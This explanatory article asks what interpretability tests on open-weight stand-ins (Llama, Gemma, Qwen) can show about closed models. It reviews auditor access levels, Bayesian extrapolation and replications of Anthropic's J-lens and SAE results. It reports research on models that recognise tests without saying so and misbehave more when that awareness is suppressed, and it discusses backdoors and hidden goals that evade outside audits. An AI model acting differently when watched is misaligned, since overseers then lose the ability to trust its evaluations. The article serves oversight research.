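# Testing interpretability methods on open-weight models when the deployed model is closed

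## What is a stand-in test, and why would a reviewer run one?

In a stand-in test, a reviewer tries a developer's interpretability method on an open-weight model instead of the closed model that the developer's safety claim is about. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Developers of proprietary models cite interpretability results when they argue that a model is safe, but most people who might want to check such an argument cannot inspect the model's internals. They can inspect those of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

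Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is a typical paper to check with a stand-in test. It describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. Anthropic used the tool during a safety test of whether its model Claude takes destructive actions while writing code. The company reported that in 16 percent of cases the sentences showed signs that Claude had recognised the situation as a test, although Claude never wrote anything of the kind. If that is right, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

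A reviewer at a university cannot repeat the measurement, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. But Anthropic did release the tool's training code, with finished versions for several open models. The reviewer can run the tool on an open model, or train a new version for Llama or Gemma, and examine the output. Claude is the target model in this test, and Llama or Gemma is the stand-in.

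### What the tools read

A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, billions of them in a large model, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for a particular text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Interpretability tools mostly work on the residual stream in the middle layers.

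A **linear probe** is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The researcher collects activations *h* from labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and fits a vector *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h* + *b* is positive for one label and negative for the other. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

A **steering vector** is a direction *v* that a researcher adds to the residual stream activation *h* while the model generates text, changing it to *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. Researchers often compute *v* by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. If the model's behaviour changes as expected, that is some evidence that the direction plays a causal role in the behaviour.

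A **sparse autoencoder (SAE)** rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, called features. The SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation accurately while keeping most features at zero. A person or another model then labels each feature after reading the texts that activate it, so the label's accuracy depends on that reader's judgement.

An **activation oracle** is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It is trained on such questions with known answers.

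A **natural language autoencoder (NLA)**, the tool in the Claude case, needs no questions. Anthropic makes three copies of the model under study. One stays frozen and supplies activations, another writes a description of each activation, and the third tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Nobody knows the right description in advance, so training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, which rewards truth only indirectly. Anthropic found that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details that are not in the text, and its researchers rely more on recurring themes than on single statements.

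The **Jacobian lens (J-lens)** is a method for reading the words a model is disposed to say from one of its inner layers. It uses a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that here records how small changes at the inner layer would alter the model's final output.

### Which tool needs which access

None of these tools works on text alone, which is all an ordinary user of a closed model gets. Log-probabilities, the model's scores for the tokens it might write, give slightly more access to the model than text does.

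| What the reviewer has | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|
| Text in, text out | Test behaviour; use none of the six tools |
| Log-probabilities | Estimate how likely an answer is without sampling it many times; still none of the six |
| Activations, read-only | Fit linear probes and train SAEs; use an activation oracle or NLA that the developer hosts |
| Activations open to change, with gradients | Steer the model; compute a J-lens |
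| Weights | Use all six, and train a new NLA from copies of the model |
| Training data | Trace a behaviour to its source; no tool needs the developer's data in order to run |

Auditors call the top row black-box access. White-box access means full use of activations, gradients and weights, and grey-box access is anything in between.

Early in 2024, as far as the public knew, outside evaluators of the leading closed models relied almost entirely on black-box access (the top row). Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this could not support a serious audit. An auditor can try only a minute share of the possible inputs, so a clean result may mean that nobody tried an input that reveals the problem. Backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour, are especially easy to miss. The auditor also cannot study the model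 apart from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test cases can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, since the reasons it gives tend not to match the process that produced the answer.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the person it is talking to, as an example of what access to internals would add. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model shifts its answers to suit a user's politics. With only text, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for the shift. With activations, the auditor can try to train a classifier that recovers the user's politics from the model's internal state. If no classifier could do so, the model would lack the information it needs to pander. That would be stronger evidence than any number of transcripts, but one failed classifier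 doesn't show that all others would fail, and Casper and colleagues themselves call the methods imperfect.

Casper and colleagues also record an early success for stand-ins. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to construct them on an open model, then trying them on the closed one. This worked as evidence because an attack is text that anyone can paste into the closed model to see whether it succeeds. A reading of activations can't be checked on the closed model this way, which causes most of the difficulty with stand-in tests of interpretability. They discuss one proposal that would make such a check possible, in which an auditor develops a test on a mock version of the model and data, then submits it to run on the real ones.

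Two years later the discussion had moved on to how much access, and of what sort. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed. Their starting point is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that is. They propose three levels:

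- **AL1** gives black-box access, including to versions without safety training and to the raw chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers), with limited information about training and safeguards.
- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling and a fuller account of the developer's own evaluations.
- **AL3** adds activations and gradients, direct access to the safety filters, and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

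The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

For interpretability, the important boundary is between AL2 and AL3. The taxonomy classes reading inner activations as grey-box access, but its itemised list for AL2 omits them. A reviewer at AL2 could therefore retrain the model on custom data but could not fit a linear probe to its activations. More documents would not make up for this, because Charnock and colleagues expect some faults, including backdoors, to be very hard to find from outside even for an evaluator with the whole training set. In January 2026 they wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

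### What outside evaluators get today

Reviewers gained much more access during 2026, though mostly to text and documents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

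In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, explained why chains of thought would not be enough. A chain of thought reveals evaluation awareness, a model's capacity to tell a test from real use, only where the model writes it down. In Anthropic's analysis of its Claude Mythos Preview model, written signs of awareness appeared at a rate of 0.8 percent, while probes and a tool that puts activations into words found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent. An evaluator with access only to text would have had only the smaller number. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the internal representation of being in a test, some forms of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research therefore asked for activations, a version of the model that evaluators can steer, and a general rule that outsiders get whatever the developer's own evaluators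 used.

Timing was another complaint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out in September that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Arrangements made that autumn partly addressed this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and it does not give them access to model architecture.

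OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The terms differ considerably:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". OpenAI may withhold information from them on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported.
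- Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models and their raw chains of thought. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that this is not comparable to an employee's access, and that the agreement bars publication of results on internal-only models.
- METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can sample from checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from along the way.
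- Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals. The main audience for their work is OpenAI's own staff, although, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted, Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire's assignment comes closest to the white-box pilot that did not exist in January, but it is a doubtful example of outside review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked a lot like contract work.

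Developers hold back the rest for security and commercial reasons. Anthropic cites both, saying that some of what it knows could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns apply to activations. Access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model and, in the worst case, to recover some of its weights. Even one raw activation vector reveals the model's width at that layer, because the vector's length equals that width. Charnock and colleagues list such dimensions among the architectural details that developers guard, so sharing raw activations is hard to reconcile with a rule that keeps architecture secret. Supervising visitors also takes staff time.

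Casper and colleagues considered the risk of leaks manageable. They said auditors could run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They suggested that a developer's employees, whom rivals regularly try to hire, may be a greater source of leaks than auditors. They also conceded that building an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure was still a research problem.

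A few people at organisations the developers picked can see part of the internals of some closed models, but they may not be free to publish what they find. Academics, journalists and corporate customers see none of the internals. With an open-weight model, an academic can use every tool in the table, train a known flaw into it to see whether a tool finds the flaw, and publish everything without asking permission.

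### Method claims and findings

Anthropic makes two claims in the Claude case, and what the academic learns depends on which one is in question. The claim about the method is that an NLA trained the way Anthropic describes gives correct readings of activations under stated conditions. The claim about one model is that in 16 percent of cases in a particular test, Claude registered that it was being tested but did not write this.

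Suppose the reviewer trains an NLA on Gemma and puts Gemma through similar coding tests. If the reviewer can independently establish what Gemma's activations encode, and the NLA's descriptions match, then the method claim has held up on one more model. But this neither supports nor undermines the finding about the closed model. Whether Gemma's descriptions mention a test in half of all cases or in none, the result is about Gemma, which a different company trained differently.

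The method claim and the finding can also fail separately on Claude itself. NLAs might be sound and the 16 percent figure still wrong, for instance because whoever sorted the descriptions counted every vague hint of artificiality as awareness of a test. Or NLAs might be unreliable in general even though Claude was aware of being tested, which probes or some other tool could show. A reviewer who reports only that "the result did not replicate on Gemma" hasn't specified whether "the result" means the method's accuracy or Claude's awareness of the test.

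## What does success on an open model show about a model the reviewer cannot open?

When a method passes a test on an open stand-in model, that is good evidence that it works on that model, but weaker evidence that it works on the closed one. How much weaker depends on how similar the two models are in the respects that matter to the method.

Take an invented case. A developer argues that its closed model is safe, partly because an NLA run on the model's activations produced no description of a hidden goal. A reviewer trains a hidden goal into Gemma, trains an NLA on it, and finds that the descriptions reveal the goal. To get from this success to the developer's conclusion, the reviewer has to accept four things:

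1. The method works on the stand-in.
2. The method also works on the target.
3. The developer applied it correctly to the target.
4. The reading supports the safety claim.

The Gemma test directly checks only whether the method works on the stand-in. It is evidence about whether the method works on the target only to the extent that the two models are similar. It provides no evidence about whether the developer read a suitable layer, tried enough prompts or examined the version it later released. It also cannot settle whether the lack of a hidden goal in those descriptions is a good reason to call the model safe.

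Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Before the test, the reviewer sees a 0.6 chance that the method works on Gemma. If it does, the chance that it also works on the target is 0.7. If it works on both, the chance that the developer applied it correctly is 0.9, and if all of that holds, the chance that the reading supports the safety claim is 0.8. The chance that the whole argument holds is the product:

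0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30

A convincing test on Gemma might raise the 0.6 to 0.95, which would lift the product to 0.48. Complete certainty about Gemma would lift it only to 0.504, the product of the other three numbers. After that test, more tests on Gemma would add almost nothing, whereas evidence that raised the 0.7 to 0.9 would take the product from 0.48 to 0.62.

This product differs from the chance that the model is safe, because a developer can make a bad argument for a safe model. The developer doesn't strictly need the method to work on Gemma, because it could fail there and still work on the target. Gemma is relevant only because the reviewer can test it. The reviewer wants to know how much a result on Gemma should change the estimate for the target.

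### How far one result should move the estimate

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result, if the method works on the target) / P(result, if it does not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate where it was, however impressive the test.

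The example also uses the following invented numbers. If the method fails on Gemma, it still has a 0.325 chance of working on the target, so its overall chance of working on the target is 0.55 before the test. The test is accurate, passing 95 percent of methods that work on Gemma and 7.5 percent of those that don't.

A pass has a likelihood ratio of nearly 13 as evidence that the method works on Gemma, but only 1.75 as evidence that it works on the target. The ratio is lower for the target because a method that fails there may well still work on Gemma (four times in ten in this example), and it will then usually pass.

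| Probability (invented) that | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| the method works on the stand-in | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| the method works on the target | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| all four links hold | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

In the example, a failure moves the estimate for the target further than a pass does, because a failure is more surprising on an easy test. If *p* is the chance of a pass when the method works on the target, and *q* is the chance of a pass when it doesn't, then a pass multiplies the odds that the method works on the target by *p*/*q*, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). As long as *p* is larger than *q*, a failure is stronger evidence when *p* + *q* is more than 1 (loosely, an easy test), and a pass is stronger when the sum is less than 1 (a hard test). Here *p* is about 0.74 and *q* about 0.43, so the sum is about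 1.17.

A test can be hard to pass on a small open model. An NLA's descriptions come from a copy of the model under study, so a weak model may write poor descriptions even if the technique would work well on a stronger one. Suppose the chance of passing is 0.3 if the technique works on the closed model (*p*) and 0.05 if it doesn't (*q*). A pass then multiplies the odds that the technique works on the closed model by six, while a failure cuts them by only about a quarter.

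If a developer claims that a method works on any language model, one properly run failure on Gemma refutes that claim. The method could still work on this particular target, though in the example the probability that it does falls from 0.55 to 0.35. The 0.04 in the bottom row means only that the reviewer can no longer reach the developer's conclusion through Gemma, not that the conclusion is false.

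### What the two models have to share

These results depend on the gap between the invented 0.7 and 0.325. If the method were just as likely to work on the target whether or not it worked on Gemma, the two numbers would be equal and the test on Gemma would provide no evidence about the target. The reviewer therefore needs some reason to expect that success on Gemma makes success on the target more likely.

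Physicists face a similar problem with black holes. Theory predicts that black holes emit Hawking radiation, but it is far too weak to detect. Some physicists therefore build "dumb holes", flows of fluid from which sound cannot escape, much as light cannot escape from a black hole, and look for the equivalent radiation there. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) worked out when radiation from the fluid should raise confidence in radiation from the black hole. They found that it isn't enough for the two systems to obey equations of the same form. Both effects must also depend on a shared assumption, which the physicist is neither certain is true nor certain is false. Here, the assumption is that physics at extremely high frequencies makes no significant difference to the radiation.

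For a stand-in test, the assumption might be that the method relies only on features that the two models share. In that setting, the formula that Dardashti and colleagues derived for the effect of a pass on the target's probability becomes:

increase = *x*(1 − *x*) / P(pass) × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × (*e*₁ − *e*₀) × (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

Here *x* is the probability that the shared assumption is true. The chance that the method works on the stand-in is *s*₁ if the assumption is true and *s*₀ if it is false, and *t*₁ and *t*₀ are the same chances for the target. The chance of a pass is *e*₁ if the method works on the stand-in and *e*₀ if it doesn't. If *s*₁ = *s*₀, *t*₁ = *t*₀ or *e*₁ = *e*₀, the test does not change the estimate for the target. The table uses *x* = 0.5, *s*₁ = 0.9, *s*₀ = 0.3, *t*₁ = 0.85 and *t*₀ = 0.25. With the pass rates already given, a pass raises the estimate for the target by 0.13,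 from 0.55 to 0.68.

As the method succeeds on more stand-ins, the reviewer becomes sure of the shared assumption, and the estimate for the target approaches *t*₁, which is 0.85 here, but never exceeds it. In the cases that Dardashti and colleagues plotted, three or four successes were enough to bring the estimate to about this limit if the assumption started out more likely than not. Dardashti and colleagues had very different physical systems in mind, such as cold gases and optical media. Llama, Gemma and Qwen share the same basic design, the transformer, so three successes on them are weaker evidence than three on unlike systems. Dardashti and colleagues also proved, under their assumptions, that an experiment is more informative when its designers were less sure beforehand that their model of the lab system was right. By the same reasoning, a reviewer learns little by repeating a method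 on an open model where its inventors have already shown that it works.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018) reject this kind of inference altogether in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*. An experiment can reveal something about the system in the laboratory (internal validity) without revealing anything about the wider class the experimenter cares about (external validity). A physicist who applies a result from the fluid to the black hole must assume that the theory describes the black hole correctly, which is what the experiment was supposed to help establish. Crowther and colleagues conclude that experiments on the fluid neither confirm nor disconfirm anything about black holes. On this view, failures on Gemma would be as irrelevant to the target model as successes.

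Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, make a related objection about the starting probabilities. Suppose a second reviewer agrees with everything about Gemma and also starts at 0.55 for the target, but thinks the shared assumption matters little for the target, with *t*₁ at 0.6 and *t*₀ at 0.5. The same pass moves this reviewer only from 0.55 to 0.57, and nothing in the test shows which reviewer is right. Linnemann and Wüthrich hold that a result so sensitive to its starting assumptions is a reason to investigate further but does not yet count as confirmation. They also see a dilemma in trying to support those assumptions better, because speculative theory doesn't justify enough confidence, while well-established knowledge of the target would make the experiment on the stand-in unnecessary.

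The dilemma is probably less severe for language models than for black holes, and their own example of good practice suggests why. Astronomers first analysed each gravitational-wave signal using default assumptions about the objects that produced it. Once they had a catalogue of signals, they based those assumptions on the whole population, and one mass estimate for a 2017 merger fell from 45 to 38 times the mass of the sun. Reviewers could similarly test a method on many open models, count how often success on one goes with success on another, and replace the guessed 0.7 with that frequency. Nobody can do this for Hawking radiation, because it has never been observed from any black hole.

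The frequency would still come from open models, and a closed target may be larger than all of them or have had very different training. The range of models studied is also narrow. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reported that the vast majority of research on internal mechanisms had covered just three families of models. It listed the transfer of methods and the transfer of conclusions as separate open questions. On the transfer of conclusions, Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found no clear principles for deciding when a mechanism in one model also exists in another, and proposed five kinds of correspondence to look for.

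### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of science call the general difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Daniel Steel set it out in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Steel writes that extrapolation "is worthwhile only when there are important limitations on what one can learn" by studying the target directly. But it is hard to show that the stand-in resembles the target without knowing a lot about the target, and a researcher who knows that much may not need the stand-in.

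One approach is to assume similarity until somebody finds a relevant difference, which Steel calls simple induction. Trott points out the odd consequence that extrapolation looks most justified where researchers know least. A reviewer relies on simple induction when they let Gemma stand in for Google's closed Gemini models merely because Google made both.

Steel's answer is **comparative process tracing**. The researcher works out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the stand-in, then compares the stand-in and the target only at steps where a difference is likely and would matter. The most useful step to compare is a bottleneck, a late step through which any influence on the outcome must pass. If the cause still makes a difference at the bottleneck in the target, no earlier dissimilarity has blocked it, so the researcher does not need to examine the earlier steps.

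His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer than others, but many of those people also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too, and a trial would have been unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Later, a product of the poison attached to DNA in rats' liver cells and produced a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were, although they had not followed the whole process in a living person.

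Khosrowi (2019) notes in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that not everyone agrees this escapes the circle. His own objection is that the aflatoxin case was unusually favourable, because both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred in humans and researchers only had to decide whether one had caused the other. Often neither the cause nor the effect has yet occurred in the target. Suppose free bed nets reduce malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they would do so in another, where people might use them as fishing nets instead. If the second region has never had bed nets, its statistics can't settle this.

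Steel's answer works for language models when the question is about behaviour. A reviewer with text-only access can observe the target only at its output, but for these questions the output is a bottleneck, because whatever happens inside a model can affect users only through it. To find out whether test-like wording in a prompt changes a model's behaviour, for example, the reviewer can vary the wording on both models and compare their outputs.

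The accuracy of an NLA is a different question, because the model does not use the tool's description of an activation to produce its answer. Two models could give the same answers from differently organised activations, and the NLA could read one set well and the other badly. Comparing the models' outputs would not reveal this. The reviewer has never seen the tool run on the target, so this case is closer to the bed nets than to the aflatoxins.

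In the aflatoxin case, researchers had human cells to experiment on. The reviewer would similarly need some small part of the target's internals, such as activations from one layer on a fixed set of prompts. Alternatively, the reviewer could design a test on a mock model and the developer could run it on the real one, an arrangement that Casper and colleagues discussed. The reviewer could then check, for example, whether an NLA rebuilds the target's activations as accurately as it rebuilds Gemma's. A large gap would be a warning, though a close match would not prove the NLA's descriptions true. Without any internal access, the reviewer can't use the method. Even when the method succeeds, Khosrowi describes the result as a claim that one thing makes a difference to another in the target. It would not yield an amount, such as the 16 percent that Anthropic reported for Claude.

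### The case for testing in the open

Outsiders do no better by studying the closed model directly instead of a stand-in. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, ask whether researchers can draw reliable conclusions from each kind of model. For research on internal mechanisms, they answer "No" for closed models and "Sometimes" for open-weight ones.

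Critics give three reasons for distrusting closed models, meaning products that take in text and return text. Companies change these products, sometimes without announcement. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60 percent between their March and June 2023 versions. Companies also surround the language model with hidden instructions, filters and tools such as web search, so an outsider can't be sure which part produced an answer. Finally, the text doesn't show the model's internal states, which researchers need to answer many questions.

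Two of these problems also affect the developer's safety argument, and success on Gemma can't solve either one. A developer can inspect its own model, but findings from one version may not hold after an update, and findings about the language model alone don't cover the filters and tools around it.

With an open-weight model, a researcher can keep a fixed copy, run it without the surrounding product and record every activation. Michaelov and colleagues say open weights are only sometimes enough, because some explanations of a model's behaviour also require its training data, or several training runs that differ only in their random starting points. They add that open weights don't make up for bad study design. They give authors a checklist covering whether a paper's claims generalise, whether readers can obtain the identical system, and whether the available information supports the claims.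 They exempt existence proofs, which claim only that some system did something once. A successful test on an open stand-in is an existence proof that the method can work on a language model, but a reviewer who extends the result to the closed target model is generalising and has to justify that.

Within this limit, tests on a stand-in model have advantages that inspections of closed models rarely match. Anyone can download the same weights, rerun the code and look for mistakes, even years later. The closed model's developer doesn't choose the prompts and can't withhold an unwelcome result. A reviewer who has trained a goal into the stand-in knows what the method should find, which even the developer may not know for a deployed model. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart also reduce the cost by giving researchers free access to the internal states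 of widely used open models.

A public failure also matters for other models. If a technique reports hidden goals in Gemma that nobody put there and no other test can find, every developer who relies on that technique has to explain why its own model is different. Developers, unlike outside reviewers, have the access needed to check whether it is.

A test on a stand-in model is most valuable alongside a different kind of evidence. In *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, Evans and Thebault (2020) defend inferences from accessible systems to inaccessible ones when independent lines of reasoning support them, an approach they call inductive triangulation. A developer's own check on the target and an outsider's public test on Gemma are a promising pair because they are open to different errors. The developer may have reported its results selectively, and Gemma may be a poor stand-in. If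 both checks favour the method, dismissing their agreement would require both errors to have occurred.

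## Do developers' published results reappear on open models?

Researchers have rerun several of Anthropic's interpretability results on open models, and most have reappeared in part. The clearest example is from Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The paper introduced the J-lens and argues that Claude keeps a small set of concepts in something like a working memory, where it can report them and reason with them.

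Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on its global workspace paper and published their responses in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One of them was Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His commentary, which he also posted separately as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), includes a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, worked from an advance draft of the paper.

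### How the J-lens works

To find the words that an activation disposes the model to say, Anthropic first computes one matrix for each layer *l*:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*f*(*t*′) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*)

It then reads an activation *h*ₗ with:

lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt. Call the activation at layer *l* and token position *t* *h*ₗ(*t*), and call the final-layer activation at the same or a later position *f*(*t*′).
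2. Work out how a tiny change in each number in *h*ₗ(*t*) would alter each number in *f*(*t*′). The resulting table of derivatives is the Jacobian.
3. Average these tables over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts. A table from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with whatever the word is doing in that context, and averaging leaves mostly the disposition.
4. To read a new activation, multiply it by *J*ₗ, which estimates its effect on the final layer.
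5. Apply the model's own last steps. "Norm" rescales the vector, the matrix *W* turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The reading is the list of tokens with the highest scores.

An older technique, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and treats a middle-layer activation as if it were the final one. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two methods agree closely in the last few layers, but the logit lens is hard to interpret in earlier ones.

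Researchers can also use the J-lens to change a model's activations. Each token has a direction at each layer, so a researcher can measure how much of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions an activation contains and swap the two amounts without changing the rest of the activation. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" stood out in the lens just before the answer, and Claude answered "Soccer". When they swapped the two amounts, it answered "Rugby".

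A further experiment supports the idea that J-lens directions are special. Gurnee and colleagues split Claude's internal representation of each concept into a part that a few of these directions could express and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but replacing it with another concept's put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

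Claude could also hold a concept in this space on request. When the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top lens reading at several layers.

### What reappeared in Qwen

Nanda's team computed its lens from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. This saved a lot of computation and probably reduced accuracy only slightly, since Anthropic found in its comparisons that 10 prompts work almost as well as 1,000. The team had to write new test questions that Qwen could answer.

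| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swap the concept that the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Tell the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Look for a distinct band of middle layers | Similar bands, but less clean |
| Multilingual prompts | Reading and swapping both worked |
| Typos | Reproduced |
| Association | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success |
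| Factual recall in several steps | Some effect, but open to a simpler explanation |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

How to count the association result is a matter of judgement. Nanda's test questions allowed only one correct answer, which made the task very hard, and when he looked at individual examples, he saw relevant words ranked well above others. These are fair reasons not to call the result a failure, but a sceptic could reasonably leave it out of the count.

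To complete the factual prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris". If it does, replacing "France" with another country in the middle layers should change the final answer more effectively than replacing "Paris", which the model has not yet worked out. Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern in Claude. In Nanda's tests on Qwen, replacing the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and that pairs such as France and Paris are so closely related inside the model that replacing one partly replaces the other. His swaps therefore don't show that Qwen reasons in two steps.

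The two outright failures matter because Nanda had found the corresponding results on Claude especially persuasive. In Claude, the intermediate values of a sum appeared in successive bands of layers, in the order one would calculate them. Changing a planned rhyme in a poem also changed the words leading up to it, so that a line ended with "the coming fight" instead of "the morning light". Nanda thinks experimenter error or Qwen's weaker abilities could plausibly explain both failures, but he did not test which.

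Nanda also found a signal in Qwen that Anthropic had not reported in Claude. When Qwen processed ambiguous text, such as a line that might belong to a poem, the lens showed tokens meaning "what does it mean". Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases like this one. When the team steered against these tokens, Qwen recognised puns and rhymes less often. For example, when told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, the steered model responded by praising the egg's nutritional value and missed the joke. Nanda calls these results preliminary. A J-lens can only display concepts that have their own token, so a difference between two models' readings may come from their vocabularies. He suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have the same internal signal but no single token for it.

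### What Nanda concluded about Claude

Nanda accepts that Claude has a working memory of this kind and that the J-lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. He bases this mainly on Anthropic's experiments on Claude, which he calls overwhelming on the central point, and on theoretical reasons he had to expect such a memory in any capable language model. The Qwen results support the general idea but don't confirm the details, some of which he thinks may not hold in other models. He takes no strong position on whether the memory resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists consider the basis of conscious thought.

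Nanda is more cautious about the safety results. Gurnee and colleagues reported that words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in J-lens readings of Claude during a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, and that suppressing the underlying representations could bring out bad behaviour. Nanda finds the readings fairly persuasive but not the suppression experiment, because suppressing the direction for "fake" also makes Claude less likely to write the word, and what a model has already written influences what it does next. If the J-lens showed signs of evaluation awareness that Claude had not written down, he would raise his estimate that Claude was aware "by a moderate amount". He expects many false positives and sees the J-lens mainly as a source of hypotheses for an auditor to check by other means.

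His replication could not settle these questions because it covered none of the paper's safety case studies. But it helped convince him that the method was worth building for Gemini, a closed model whose internals his team can examine. This is a sensible way to use a successful replication on an open model, because the next test is on Gemini itself.

### Sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.1

Anthropic's best-known SAE results come from its 2024 paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others for errors in code and for sycophantic praise. Strengthening a feature could change what Claude wrote. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, January 2026) tested whether these results hold up on Llama 3.1 8B.

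They used Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with one 32,768-feature SAE for each of the model's 32 layers. The feature descriptions came from OpenAI's o4-mini.

The basic results reappeared. A layer 18 feature described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences, from ones about physics and beetles to ones about cappuccino. Steering worked as well. Llama normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but strengthening the feature by a coefficient of 2 changed this to coffee. Features for sadness, lists and conditional phrases also behaved as their descriptions suggested.

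Ronge and colleagues then looked for cases where the method broke down, and found them easily:

- **Wrong descriptions.** A feature in layer 29 described as "references to coffee" in fact activated on the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, Llama avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket". A supposed Morocco feature also activated on "morsel" and "morals".
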